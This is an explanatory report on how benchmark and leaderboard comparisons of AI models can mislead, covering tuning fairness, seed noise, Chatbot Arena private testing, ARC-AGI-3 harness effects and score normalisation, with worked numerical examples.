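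Inputs such as the hour and date also affect the results. The original iTransformer experiments included them, but those for an older model, PatchTST, did not. Under those conditions, iTransformer's error on solar power data is about 12% lower than PatchTST's (0.197 against 0.225). When both models receive the calendar information, PatchTST's error falls to 0.196 and iTransformer's lead disappears. Moretti and colleagues conclude that researchers should not compare their new results with numbers copied from earlier papers unless they can guarantee an identical set-up.

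Some forecasting papers give their own method more history than the baselines. *Channel Dependence, Limited Lookback Windows, and the Simplicity of Datasets* (Abdelmalak, Madhusudhanan and colleagues, 2025) reports that one paper varied this "lookback window" for its own method but kept its baselines at 96 time steps. The 2025 study tuned the window as a hyperparameter, gave each model 20 tuning trials for every dataset and forecast length, and averaged the results over five seeds. PatchTST, a model from 2023, returned to first place on the seven standard datasets, with an average rank of 2.14 out of ten.

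A weak baseline can also look strong when a better one is missing. In *Seeking SOTA*, Saqur, Bergmeir and colleagues (2026) complain that forecasting papers still leave out simple statistical methods, even though Zeng and colleagues showed in 2022 that one-layer linear models beat the leading Transformers on all nine standard datasets. In the re-run by Moretti and colleagues, a separate linear regression for each series had the lowest squared error on the weather data, ahead of every neural network.

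But fair conditions still leave open the choice of datasets. Abdelmalak and colleagues also tested the models on six simulated physical systems, such as a double pendulum, in which the series strongly influence one another. There, PatchTST's average rank worsened to 5.17. The best model was a version of Crossformer that combines information across series, with an average rank of 1.50, compared with 8.14 on the standard datasets.

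### Seeds and test software

Much of the recent research on reasoning has used small language models and short mathematics tests, so chance can easily make a baseline look weak. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) tested nine models 20 times each, changing only the random seed. On AIME'24, a set of 30 competition problems worth 3.3 percentage points each, scores varied by up to 15 points.

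The same model's AIME'24 score also varied by up to eight points across five computing clusters, even after averaging over several seeds. Switching between two popular testing programs left one model at 26.6% but lowered another from 22.2% to 17.7%, doubling the gap between them. That comparison used only three seeds, so part of the change could be noise.

Hochlehnert and colleagues then re-tested published models, using the same program for all of them, the best answering settings they could find for each, and ten seeds on the smallest tests. The table covers R1-Distill, a 1.5-billion-parameter model from DeepSeek, and six models that other teams made from it by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for answers that pass a check. The figures after ± are standard deviations between runs.

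| Model | AIME'24 | AIME'25 | MATH500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill (baseline) | 28.7 ± 4.8 | 22.3 ± 5.2 | 84.9 ± 0.3 |
| Open-RS1 | 28.9 ± 6.0 | 21.3 ± 4.2 | 85.1 ± 0.8 |
| Open-RS2 | 31.3 ± 7.7 | 22.7 ± 5.6 | 84.1 ± 0.2 |
| Open-RS3 | 29.7 ± 4.6 | 24.7 ± 6.5 | 84.2 ± 1.1 |
| STILL-3 | 34.7 ± 5.5 | 24.0 ± 6.4 | 86.6 ± 1.9 |
| FastCuRL | 36.3 ± 4.3 | 27.0 ± 3.7 | 87.9 ± 1.2 |
| DeepScaleR | 37.0 ± 6.6 | 30.3 ± 4.3 | 87.8 ± 1.0 |

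The Open-RS team had reported gains of 10–15% on several tests, but Hochlehnert and colleagues found no significant improvement in their re-test. Only DeepScaleR improved robustly, gaining about eight points on each AIME test. FastCuRL gained nearly as much on the 2024 problems but less on the 2025 ones, which they interpret as a sign of overfitting to the older test.

Their judgement that STILL-3 showed no significant improvement seems a little harsh. Its six-point lead on AIME'24 is about 2.6 times the standard error, if only the variation between runs is counted. But 30 questions are a small sample however often a model answers them, and the lead shrinks to 1.7 points on AIME'25.

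The re-test confirmed other claims, so careful testing does not shrink every gain. Fine-tuning a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model on worked solutions from stronger models produced large, consistent gains. OpenThinker, for instance, scored 30.5% on AIME'24 and 26.0% on AIME'25, against 12.3% and 7.3% for the model it started from.

All of these seeds affected how finished models answered. Nobody retrained the models, so the results don't show how much luck affected their training. A second run of the DeepScaleR recipe might produce a better or worse model.

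### Under-reported baselines in reinforcement learning

In 2025 Chandak, Goel and Prabhu looked at seven widely shared papers on reinforcement learning for language models, some of which reported gains from random rewards or from training on a single example. They compared the score each paper gave for its model before reinforcement learning with scores that the model's developer or Hochlehnert and colleagues had reported for the same model. Most of the papers had reported baselines that were much too low, and several trained models scored below the correctly tested baseline.

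*Spurious Rewards*, one of the seven, reports that training with random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on the MATH500 test by 21.4 points. The paper's baseline was about 49%, but Hochlehnert and colleagues measured 64.3% for the same model. If the score after training was right, about 15 of the 21.4 points came from the low baseline.

That "if" matters because Chandak and colleagues didn't re-test the trained models. In a comment on the LessWrong version of *Incorrect Baseline Evaluations Call into Question Recent LLM-RL Claims*, a reader pointed out that a better test set-up might have added 15 points to both scores and left the gain unchanged. Chandak and colleagues agreed that re-testing both would be ideal but said that, as far as they knew, the papers' authors had not released the trained models.

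The reader concluded that the papers had provided too little evidence for their claims, not that the claims were wrong. A comparison with other people's scores can establish little more than this. The comparison also has the fault that Moretti and colleagues warn about, because some official Qwen scores came from prompts with worked examples while some of the papers used none. Chandak and colleagues reply that a method that claims to improve reasoning should at least beat adding examples to the prompt, which requires no training.

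### Giving every model the same practice

Models are trained on different data, which prepares them for different tests. To remove the resulting advantages, Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, fine-tuned every model on each benchmark's own training examples before testing it on the usual questions.

The researchers used 61 open-weight models from six families, with between 70 million and 14 billion parameters, and 24 benchmarks that covered language, common sense, general knowledge, science, mathematics and medicine. They fine-tuned each model on up to 50,000 examples from a benchmark, with five passes through the data at each of three learning rates, and kept the version that did best on separate validation questions. This produced 1,464 fine-tuned models, one for each combination of model and benchmark.

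They ranked the models on each benchmark and compared the rankings for all 276 pairs of benchmarks.

| Comparison | Kendall correlation as released | After identical fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs of benchmarks | 0.52 | 0.76 |
| The two mathematics benchmarks | 0.55 | 0.84 |
| Language understanding vs question answering | 0.37 | 0.76 |
| NQ-Open vs all others | 0.23 | 0.74 |

When models were tested as released, two benchmarks ranked 76% of model pairs in the same order on average. Fine-tuning the models first raised this to 88%, halving the disagreement. Agreement rose for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks.

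On NQ-Open, a test of factual questions, the 14-billion-parameter Qwen1.5-14B as released ranked about 50th of the 61 models, just below a Pythia model with 410 million parameters. After both were trained on the task, Qwen1.5-14B ranked about 14th and the Pythia model about 58th. Qwen1.5-14B evidently could do much better but had not learned to answer in the way the test required.

Fine-tuning might have created this agreement instead of revealing it, for example by making all the models more alike. To check, Zhang and colleagues measured how well each model predicted new text from 2025, which none of the models could have seen in training. Among models that had not been through instruction tuning (training to follow users' requests), the ranking on this measure before any fine-tuning had an average correlation of 0.78 with the task rankings after it. The later rankings therefore reflect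 differences that existed before fine-tuning. For instruction-tuned models the correlation was only 0.51, but this lower figure is weaker evidence against the method than it seems, because instruction tuning itself makes models worse at predicting ordinary text.

A single underlying score per model accounted for 70% of the variation in the table of results before fine-tuning and 86% after. Much of the disagreement between benchmarks may therefore come from differences in how models were prepared for the tasks, rather than differences in their ability.

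It is less clear how much of the benchmark lottery this explains. The models differed in size by a factor of up to 200, so many comparisons were easy, and the averages don't show whether the benchmarks agreed on the winner. The researchers also dropped six benchmarks because of anomalies in fine-tuning, such as more than a fifth of the models failing to improve, which probably made the method look somewhat better. VTAB is a counterexample, because its image models had all trained on examples of each task and the winner still depended on the tasks.

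The method also differs from an ordinary benchmark because it measures a model's potential after adaptation, which a company needs to know if it plans to fine-tune a model on its own data. The ordinary score is more useful to someone who will use the model without fine-tuning it, and for that person Qwen1.5-14B's poor showing on NQ-Open was a real fault. Zhang and colleagues accept this and recommend reporting both scores.

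Many newer benchmarks come without training examples, and some companies don't make it easy for outsiders to fine-tune their models. The evidence for train-before-test therefore comes from fairly small open-weight models.

### What counts as equal

"Equal tuning" could mean the same settings, the same number of trials, or tuning until nothing improves. The LoRA and optimiser results are good reasons to reject identical settings. An equal number of trials is better, but it disadvantages methods with more hyperparameters to search. Lee and colleagues avoided this problem by leaving out LoRA versions with several extra hyperparameters, so their conclusion may not apply to those versions. Tuning until nothing improves is the fairest option but takes the most compute. Even Wen and colleagues changed one hyperparameter at a time in their search, which can miss a good combination.

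The computing power needed to re-run comparisons limits what researchers can check. Wen and colleagues found that the speed-ups change with model size, but they tested models only up to 1.2 billion parameters, far smaller than those companies sell. Requiring every paper to tune all its baselines exhaustively would also favour the laboratories with the most computing power.

A mistake made with every model may distort a ranking less than treating the models unequally. Tuning hyperparameters on the test set breaks a textbook rule, and *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (2026) reports that it significantly inflated scores on every benchmark studied. Models tuned this way had an unfair advantage over models whose developers had followed the rule. But when every model was tuned this way, the rankings barely changed and the best model still came first.

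Careful researchers can still reach different conclusions. Semenov and colleagues ran a large comparison of optimisers in 2025 and found that Mars and AdEMAMix beat Muon, while Wen and colleagues found that Muon beat Mars. Wen's team thinks the main reason for the disagreement is batch size, the amount of text a model processes before each update. Semenov's team did most of its tuning with batches of 20,000 to 100,000 tokens (word fragments), which suit training on a few chips. Wen's team used batches of at least 400,000 tokens, which suit training on many. Small batches make each update noisier, and Mars and AdEMAMix are designed to smooth out that noise. If this explanation is right, each team may have correctly identified the better optimiser for its own hardware.

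## What leaderboards and developers' reports show

Re-scoring and re-running show how far a developer could tilt a comparison, but not what developers actually do. Their behaviour is easiest to observe on public leaderboards, which keep a record of which models were added and removed.

### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena, which started in 2023, ranks AI models by visitors' votes. A visitor types a request, gets answers from two anonymous models and votes for the better one. The site turns the votes into scores with the Bradley-Terry model, which estimates each competitor's strength from its wins and losses, allowing for the strength of its opponents. As with chess ratings, the gap between two scores predicts how often the higher-rated model will win. A model 100 points ahead of another should win about 64% of their matchups, and one 17 points ahead should win about 52%.

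In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) audited the site using records of two million battles and 243 models from 42 developers. They also scraped 5,800 battles between January and March 2025, including the models' replies about their identity, to find unannounced models.

Singh and colleagues found that the Arena let some developers test several unreleased versions of a model at once, under aliases, and then publish a score for only one of them. The site had never announced this policy. Meta tested 27 versions in March 2025, just before it released Llama 4, and another 16 on the Arena's separate leaderboard for images. Google tested ten. Reka, a small startup, tested one, and no academic laboratory tested any. Because of this disparity, the researchers believed that only certain developers knew they could test this way.

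The Arena also decided how often each model appeared and when to retire it. On their busiest days, OpenAI's and Google's most-used models took part in 34% of all battles, while Reka's highest figure was 3.3%. The Arena had almost stopped showing 205 of the 243 models without telling their developers, although it officially listed only 47 as retired. The Bradley-Terry model needs a well-connected network of other battles to compare two models that were never paired, so these removals make the scores less reliable.

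Singh and colleagues have a stake in the matter because eight of the 13 authors work at Cohere, which competes on the Arena. They began the study after noticing that one of Cohere's models appeared in fewer battles than its commercial rivals. They disclose this in the paper. One author, Sara Hooker, coined the term "hardware lottery".

### Why the best of several scores is too high

Suppose a developer submits several equally good versions of a model. Each version's measured score is its true score plus noise, which depends on who happened to vote and what they asked. If the noise follows a normal distribution, a single version has a 6.7% chance of scoring more than 1.5 standard deviations above its true level. With ten versions, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.933¹⁰, or about 50%.

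The average excess of the best of n scores, in standard deviations, is

∫ x · n · φ(x) · Φ(x)ⁿ⁻¹ dx

where φ is the density of the normal distribution and Φ(x) is the probability of a score below x. Any of the n versions could be the best, φ(x) is the density of its scoring x, and Φ(x)ⁿ⁻¹ is the probability that all the others score lower.

| Versions tested | Average excess of the best score, in standard deviations | In Arena points, if one standard deviation is 11 points |
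|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 6 |
| 3 | 0.85 | 9 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 17 |
| 20 | 1.87 | 21 |
| 27 | 2.00 | 22 |

The 11 points come from an experiment on the real site. In March 2025 Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of Cohere's Aya-Vision-8B without telling the Arena that they were the same. One copy scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. Each score had a margin of error of about 21 points, which implies a standard deviation of about 11 if these are the usual 95% intervals. Two such scores will differ by 17 points or more about a quarter of the time, so chance alone can place identical models several ranks apart.

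Real versions of a model also differ in quality. Singh and colleagues submitted two versions of the larger Aya-Vision-32B, both serious candidates for release. They scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models between them. The 38-point gap is about 2.2 times its standard error, so voters probably did prefer the higher-scoring version.

When versions differ in quality, the highest score reflects both quality and luck. For example, suppose the true scores of ten versions have a standard deviation of 20 points and the noise has a standard deviation of 11. The measured scores then have a standard deviation of √(20² + 11²), or about 23. The highest-scoring version will score about 35 points above the average version, of which about 27 points are real and eight are luck.

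Singh and colleagues also simulated this, but their paper reports a gain of about 100 points from ten versions in one passage and about 50 points from twenty in another. These results can't both be right, because testing more versions can only raise the expected best score. The smaller figure is more plausible because it implies that two randomly chosen versions would typically differ by about 30 points, which is close to the 38 points between the two Aya-Vision-32B models. The larger figure implies a typical difference of over 70 points.

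Even the real part of the gain may not carry over to other uses, because a developer can fit a model to the Arena's voters. Singh and colleagues fine-tuned a model on different data mixtures, keeping the total amount of training fixed. Raising the share of Arena data from 0% to 70% increased the win rate on ArenaHard, a test built from Arena-style requests, from 23.5% to 49.9%, but had limited benefit on other tasks.

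Developers don't have equal access to this data. OpenAI and Google each received about a fifth of it, while 83 open-weight models received 29.7% between them. Private testing widens the gap because each extra version collects more of the visitors' requests. Cohere's share rose from 5.9% with one version on the site to 19.4% with three.

### The Arena's reply and later changes

The Arena's organisers replied that their policy was designed to stop developers from simply reporting their highest test score: "We only publish the score for the model they release publicly." In *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena*, the software developer Simon Willison (2025) quotes this reply and finds it disappointing. He points out that a developer can still test dozens of versions and release the one that scored highest.

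How much the policy helps depends on which votes count. If the published score used only votes cast after the release, the luck from private testing would disappear, and the 35-point gain in the example with ten versions would shrink to 27. If earlier votes also counted, some of the luck would remain. Either way, the developer would still benefit from choosing the version that Arena voters liked best.

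The policy also failed in the best-known case, when the Llama 4 model that reached the top of the leaderboard was not the one Meta released to the public. Willison describes the site's response as a "pseudo-apology".

The site, now called Arena, has since added a "rank spread" beside each model's rank, showing the model's best and worst possible ranks. The best is one plus the number of models whose confidence intervals lie entirely above the model's own. The worst is one plus the number of other models whose intervals reach above the bottom of the model's own. The two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B had widely overlapping intervals, so neither would count as clearly ahead of the other.

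This improves how the site reports noise, but it doesn't correct for private testing. A confidence interval is valid only if nobody picked the score for being high. An ordinary 95% interval lies entirely above the true score 2.5% of the time. If a developer tested 27 equally good versions and published the best one with its score from that test, the interval would lie entirely above the true score about half the time.

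Singh and colleagues recommend that the site permanently publish every score, including those from private tests, and cap the number of versions a developer can test at once, perhaps at three. That cap would cut the expected luck in the table above from 22 points to nine. Willison asks only for a footnote beside the top model that gives the number of versions its developer tested and their scores. Readers could then make the correction themselves.

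### One model, two scores on ARC-AGI-3

On ARC-AGI-3, which tests models on unfamiliar games, the winner depends on the harness, the software that connects the model to the game. After OpenAI objected to the official harness in July 2026, ARC Prize began reporting results from two harnesses. ARC Prize promises in its testing policy to label each result with the harness used.

The standard harness gives every model the same minimal interface. A model can write notes to carry forward, but it has to decide what to keep. The version in use that July discarded the model's reasoning and also dropped the oldest messages once the record of the game exceeded 175,000 characters, according to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). The second harness, the provider adapter, uses the memory features that each developer built for its own models, such as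 the two OpenAI switched on for its rerun.

| Model | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

Most of the November figures come from *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026), a news report on the year's results. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (November 2026) gives 79% for Claude Fable 5.2 on the standard harness, which does not change the ranking. Fable's 97.7% comes from ARC Prize's results table and was presumably obtained with the adapter, since it is far above the standard score.

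Fable leads GPT-6.2 Astra by about 11 points on the standard harness. With the adapter, it trails GPT-6.2 Astra by 2.3 points and also falls behind the older GPT-6 Astra. The games and models are the same in both cases, but two of the six pairs of models change order, which gives a Kendall correlation of 1/3 between the two rankings.

The order with the adapter is less certain, because all four scores are close to the maximum and ARC Prize runs each test only once. In ARC Prize's tests with the adapter, GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% at the "high" reasoning setting, but 98.4% and 98.6% at the two settings above it. More reasoning should not make a model worse at these games, so gaps of a point or so are probably mostly noise. The 99.9% is also a mild case of picking the highest score, because it is the best of six results, one for each reasoning setting.

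OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, said that the model "saturates ARC-AGI-3 with a 99.9% score". The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that ARC Prize had published both scores on launch day. But a reader of the headline figure could easily overestimate the improvement over GPT-5.6, which had scored 7.8% on the standard harness two months earlier. About 55 points of the apparent 92-point jump came from the newer model and the other 37 from the change of harness.

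Harnesses built by outsiders can raise scores even more. On ARC-AGI-3's 25 public games, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% with the official harness, 38.3% with OpenAI's and 95.35% with Schema, a harness presented in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026). Schema is designed to make a model write each game's rules as a program, test the program against what happens in the game and use it to plan.

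Part of Schema's score comes from selection. Zeng and colleagues reran every game on which Sol had scored below 80, using a higher reasoning setting, and kept the better of the two results. They published this rule with the score, so readers know that it includes second attempts. On Chatbot Arena, outsiders could not tell how many attempts preceded a published score.

A company that buys GPT-6.2 Astra together with OpenAI's own tools will care more about the adapter score than the standard one. The standard harness also may not have been neutral in July. The Decoder reports a dispute over whether ARC Prize tested OpenAI's model through an older type of interface that lacked features available in Anthropic's.

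### What "state of the art" claims rest on

Researchers also announce winners in their papers. Oh reports that "state-of-the-art" often appeared in the abstracts of more than 30% of papers at major AI conferences between 2021 and 2025, and examines whether benchmark leads are strong enough to support such language.

Besides the effect size introduced earlier, Oh applies two tests to each pair of models. The win rate is the share of tasks on which the model with the higher mean beats the other. The breakdown point is the smallest share of tasks whose removal would end that model's lead. The table applies all three tests to the invented models A, B and C.

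| Test | Passes if above | A's lead over B | B's lead over C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect size | 0.2 | 0.09 | 0.39 |
| Win rate | 0.6 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| Breakdown point | 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.50 |

A has the highest mean, but its lead over B fails two of the three tests. B's lead over C passes all three. A's lead passes the breakdown test only because removing one of four tasks already removes 25% of the benchmark, so no lead on four tasks can fail. The test becomes informative on larger benchmarks, where a lead that disappears when two of 57 tasks are removed depends on those two.

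Oh studied ten public leaderboards for language, vision, audio, tabular data and time series, with results up to the end of 2025. On each leaderboard, Oh compared every pair of the top 20 models, up to 190 pairs. In more than half of the comparisons, the model with the better mean failed at least one test.

On one version of the knowledge test MMLU, the failure rate was highest among the top ten models and fell as Oh extended the comparison to the top 60. Using as few as seven of the 57 subjects made little difference to the rate, which supports the earlier point that adding similar tasks doesn't average out the lottery. Relaxing any one of the thresholds on this benchmark still left more than 30% of pairs failing at least one test.

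"More than half" makes the problem sound worse than it is, because a pair counts as fragile if it fails any one of the three tests. Many of the pairs are also ones that nobody would make a claim about, such as the models in 14th and 15th place. Oh counted how often abstracts use the phrase and separately tested leads on leaderboards, but didn't check individual papers' claims against their results. The study therefore shows that a typical lead near the top of a leaderboard is too weak to support a strong claim, but not how many authors have overclaimed.

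Oh's proposed remedy takes little extra work because the tests need only the scores that authors already have. A model doesn't have to pass them all, but authors should say what their results support, which might be only that a model has the highest mean on a particular set of tasks. Oh wants conferences to make this the norm because individual authors can't change the convention. An author who describes a result modestly will probably look less successful than a rival who calls a similar one state of the art.

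Oh cites Chatbot Arena as a good example because it publishes confidence intervals. But neither those intervals nor Oh's three tests can reveal private testing, because they all start from published scores.

### Unpublished scores and motives

Singh and colleagues could count Meta's private versions but couldn't see their scores, so nobody outside Meta and the Arena knows how much Meta gained. Luck alone would have added about 22 points if all 27 versions were equally good and their scores were as noisy as those of Cohere's copies. The real gain could be larger if the versions differed a lot, or smaller if Meta chose among them for other reasons, such as cost.

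The number of versions a developer tests doesn't show its motive either, because an honest product test would leave much the same record as an attempt to game the leaderboard. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that developers normally finish training with several candidates, each better at different things, and have to choose one. Asking the public which it prefers is a sensible way to do that.

Singh and colleagues rely on circumstantial evidence for the period before they began scraping. A Gemini model took first place on 14 November 2024, an OpenAI model replaced it on 20 November, and another Gemini model regained the lead a day later. They argue that Google is unlikely to have responded so quickly without testing several versions in parallel. That is plausible, but Google may have had an update ready for other reasons.

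Gaps in developers' reports are just as hard to interpret. Most cells in Lin and Lin's table of developer-reported scores are empty, and an empty cell can mean that the developer never ran the test, ran it and disliked the result, or considered it irrelevant. Sometimes the reason is innocent, as when ARC Prize tested Claude Opus 5 at two reasoning settings on its first two benchmarks but at only one on ARC-AGI-3, which it attributes to a short testing window. Without that note, readers might suspect that someone had left out a bad score.

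Leaderboard rules can make some of this visible, but only for tests that the leaderboard runs. ArenaHard's results correlate 98.6% with Chatbot Arena's, and developers can run it privately as often as they like. A developer could test 27 versions on ArenaHard and submit only the best one to the Arena, which would accurately report that it had tested one version.

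## The arithmetic of normalising against fixed reference models

Even if developers test every model fairly and publish every result, someone still has to combine the scores from different tasks. In the invented four-task benchmark, A leads B by 30 points on the puzzles and trails it by seven on the yes/no questions. A plain average gives the 30-point lead more weight, though those points may be easier to gain. Normalising divides the difference on each task by the gap between two reference models' scores on that task.

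### The formula

If s is a model's score on a task, l is the lower reference and u is the upper reference, the normalised score is

z = (s − l) / (u − l)

A model that matches the lower reference gets 0 and one that matches the upper reference gets 1. Scores can fall below 0 or rise above 1.

Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) uses this formula to compare versions of Beam, an open-weight language model, during its development. The lower reference was a model that Reflection wanted Beam to at least match, and the upper reference was a stronger model that was the current target.

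Suppose that two reference models took the invented benchmark and got the scores in the first two rows below.

| | Quiz | Yes/no | Coding | Puzzles | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower reference (points) | 40 | 60 | 20 | 10 | – |
| Upper reference (points) | 60 | 70 | 40 | 60 | – |
| Gap (points) | 20 | 10 | 20 | 50 | – |
| A, normalised | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1.2 | 0.60 |
| B, normalised | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.825 |
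| C, normalised | 0.3 | 0.1 | 1.4 | 0.5 | 0.575 |

For example, A scored 70 on the puzzles, 60 points above the lower reference. Dividing 60 by the 50-point gap between the two references gives a normalised score of 1.2. A had the highest mean in raw points, but after normalising, B leads comfortably and A is only just ahead of C.

### Why B overtakes A

Averaging the formula over n tasks and separating the two parts gives

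mean z = (1/n) Σ s/(u − l) − (1/n) Σ l/(u − l)

The second sum contains only reference scores, so it is the same for every model. Subtracting the lower reference therefore shifts all the means by the same amount and never changes their order. The first sum adds up the raw scores, weighting each by one divided by its task's gap.

One raw point adds 1/10 to the normalised score on the yes/no questions, 1/20 on the quiz and on coding, and 1/50 on the puzzles. A's 30-point lead on the puzzles therefore shrinks to 0.6. B's seven-point lead on the yes/no questions becomes 0.7, and its eight-point leads on the quiz and on coding become 0.4 each, for a total of 1.5. This puts B ahead by 0.9 overall, or an average of 0.225 across the four tasks.

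A plain average also weights the tasks, because it counts a point the same on every task. Normalising changes those weights, which helps only if the gap between the two reference models is a good guide to how much a point should count. That seems reasonable here, since 7 points is most of the gap between a weak model and a strong one on the yes/no questions, while 30 points is a little over half the gap on the puzzles.

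But a different pair of reference models could reverse the result. A would regain the lead if the reference models were less than 20 points apart on the puzzles, because its 30-point lead there would then normalise to more than 1.5. With an upper reference of 25 on the puzzles, for instance, A's mean would be 1.3 and B's 1.175. The reference models need to be fixed in advance because someone who chose them after seeing the scores could decide which model wins.

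The lower reference also affects the weights, because it is one end of the gap. If the lower reference on the yes/no questions were 50, the score expected from random guessing, instead of 60, the gap would double and each point would count half as much. B would still win, but its lead over A would fall from 0.225 to about 0.14.

Changing a reference can also make unchanged models appear to have got worse. Reflection adopted stronger upper references during Beam's development. If the upper reference on coding rose from 40 to 60, the means of A, B and C would drop to 0.54, 0.71 and 0.40. Reflection therefore warns that its aggregate scores are directly comparable only when they use the same references.

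The formula also assumes that every point on a given task is worth the same, so a rise from 20 to 30 counts as much as a rise from 85 to 95. AIhub's *Rethinking benchmark systems for machine learning* (2020) questions this kind of assumption using two Kaggle prediction competitions. In both, the second-placed team beat the third by about 0.00008 on a measure where 1 is perfect. The leading scores were about 0.81 in one competition and 0.97 in the other, so the same gap was 0.04% of the remaining distance to a perfect score in the first and 0.26% in the second. Whether the second counts as a larger improvement depends on whether one cares about absolute or relative gains, and normalising against two reference models doesn't settle that.

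### What fixed references prevent

Suppose B's developer compares its coding score with that of an old model that scored 20, and announces a gain of 18 points. C's developer uses a stronger baseline, which scored 40, and announces a gain of eight. Anyone who saw only the two announcements would think B was the bigger advance, though C scored 48 and B only 38. Percentages are even more misleading, because B improved on its baseline by 90% and C by 20%. With the shared references in the table, B scores 0.9 on coding and C scores 1.4.

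Nematallah (2026), in *One Mean Can't Rule Them All*, describes the same mistake in research on computer hardware. When testing rules for deciding which data a processor should keep in its fast memory, some researchers divide each rule's speed on several active cores by the same rule's speed on one core. If one rule reaches a speed of 10 on one core and 12 on several, and another reaches 5 and 10, the first is faster in both settings but has the lower ratio (1.2, compared with 2).

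Shared references also limit the harm from measuring a reference badly. When an author compares one model with a baseline whose score is too low, only that model looks better than it should. With shared references, the error affects every model's score. If a testing fault gave the lower reference 10 on coding instead of 20, the gap between the two references would grow from 20 to 30, and coding would count for less in every model's mean. That could still change a close result, but here the order would remain B, A, C.

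A bad measurement of one of the compared models can still change the ranking. With the shortened puzzle answers from the earlier example, A's normalised mean would fall from 0.60 to 0.55, and C would move ahead of it.

### References that are too close together

Dividing by the gap gives a task too much weight when the gap is small. If the upper reference scored 22 on coding instead of 40, the gap would be two points, so coding would count ten times as much as before and make up about three quarters of the total weight.

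| Model | Mean, upper coding reference 40 | Upper coding reference 22 | Upper coding reference 22, clipped to 0–1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 1.725 | 0.675 |
| B | 0.825 | 2.85 | 0.85 |
| C | 0.575 | 3.725 | 0.475 |

C now wins easily, although it is last on every task except coding.

A gap that small may be due to chance. If the coding test has 100 questions, the score of a model that can solve about a fifth of them has a standard deviation of √(100 × 0.2 × 0.8) = 4 questions. The difference between two such scores has a standard deviation of nearly six questions, so repeating the test might produce a gap of eight points or a negative one. A negative gap would give better models lower normalised scores. Reflection publishes confidence intervals for differences between models, but it calculates them with the references held fixed and says that the intervals leave out this source of uncertainty.

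Clipping, a common precaution, replaces any normalised score above 1 with 1 and any below 0 with 0, which limits how much a single task can contribute. In the last column of the table, clipping puts B back in first place. But A, B and C all get 1 on coding, even though they scored 30, 38 and 48, so the benchmark no longer measures any difference between them on that task.

This loss of information gets worse as models improve. Even with the original references, clipping would cut both C's 1.4 on coding and A's 1.2 on the puzzles to 1. The newer model D, which scored at least as high as the upper reference on all four tasks, would get a perfect 1.0, and so would any better model that came later.

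*AgentHPOBench* (Huai, Fan and colleagues, 2026) uses a looser limit. It tests whether AI agents can improve 30 machine-learning experiments by adjusting the settings. The lower reference is the result with the starting settings, and the upper reference is the result that the original researchers reported. Huai and colleagues check that the gap between the two references is positive for every task, then limit each score to between −1 and 1 to reduce the influence of tasks with small gaps.

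In their results, the agents GLM-5.1, GLM-4.7 and Kimi-2.6 each averaged −1.000 on the two graph-learning tasks, so all three hit the floor on both. One of them may have performed far worse than the others, but the floor makes their normalised scores on these tasks identical. Without it, though, two tasks might have outweighed the other 28.

Taking logarithms compresses extreme scores without making them equal. *Atari-5* (2022) looks for small sets of Atari games that can stand in for the full collection. It first normalised each program's score on a game, with random play as the lower reference and a human's score as the upper one. The normalised scores still differed by many orders of magnitude between games, so it clipped scores worse than random play and took logarithms to keep the games with the largest scores from dominating.

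### Choosing tasks after normalising

If C's developer reports only the coding and puzzle results, the normalised means are 0.85 for A, 0.75 for B and 0.95 for C. C comes first even though the references are fixed and every score is correct. On the raw scores for those two tasks, C's mean is 41.5 and A's is 50. To put C first on raw scores, its developer would have needed to report coding and the yes/no questions instead, but B comes first on that pair after normalising.

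The table counts the winners across all 15 benchmarks that the four tasks can form.

| Model | First in raw points | First after normalising |
|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 2 |
| B | 5 | 11 |
| C | 2 | 2 |

B's win is more robust than A's was, because A's large lead on the puzzles no longer outweighs its losses everywhere else. If the reference models had scored close together on the puzzles, normalising would instead have given A's lead there more weight. Each developer can still find a benchmark that its own model wins. A fixed scale would also give a near-copy of the quiz as much weight as a new test.

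### Scaling from the worst model to the best

Some studies set the scale using the models being compared, so that the worst model on each task gets 0 and the best gets 1. *The Arcade Learning Environment* (2012), which introduced Atari games as a test for AI programs, calls this inter-algorithm normalisation and recommends it only as a supplement to other measures.

One drawback is that the scores don't measure how good the best model is. On the game Venture, a program called BASS got the maximum score of 1.0 because it was the best of five, although none of the five came close to a human player. With only two models, one always gets 0 and the other 1, however small the difference between them.

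The scale also changes when somebody adds or removes a model. Take a new model, E, which scores 0 on the quiz, the yes/no questions and coding but 50 on the puzzles.

| Model | Mean with A, B and C only | Mean after adding E |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.36 | 0.85 |
| B | 0.65 | 0.73 |
| C | 0.25 | 0.67 |
| E | – | 0.11 |

E comes last by a wide margin, but adding it puts A ahead of B. Without E, the ranges from worst to best were 12 points on the quiz, 8 on the yes/no questions, 18 on coding and 35 on the puzzles. E's zeros stretch the first three ranges to 58, 69 and 48, so B's normalised leads on those tasks shrink. The range on the puzzles stays at 35 because C is still the worst there, and the puzzles' share of the total weight rises from about 10% to 35%.

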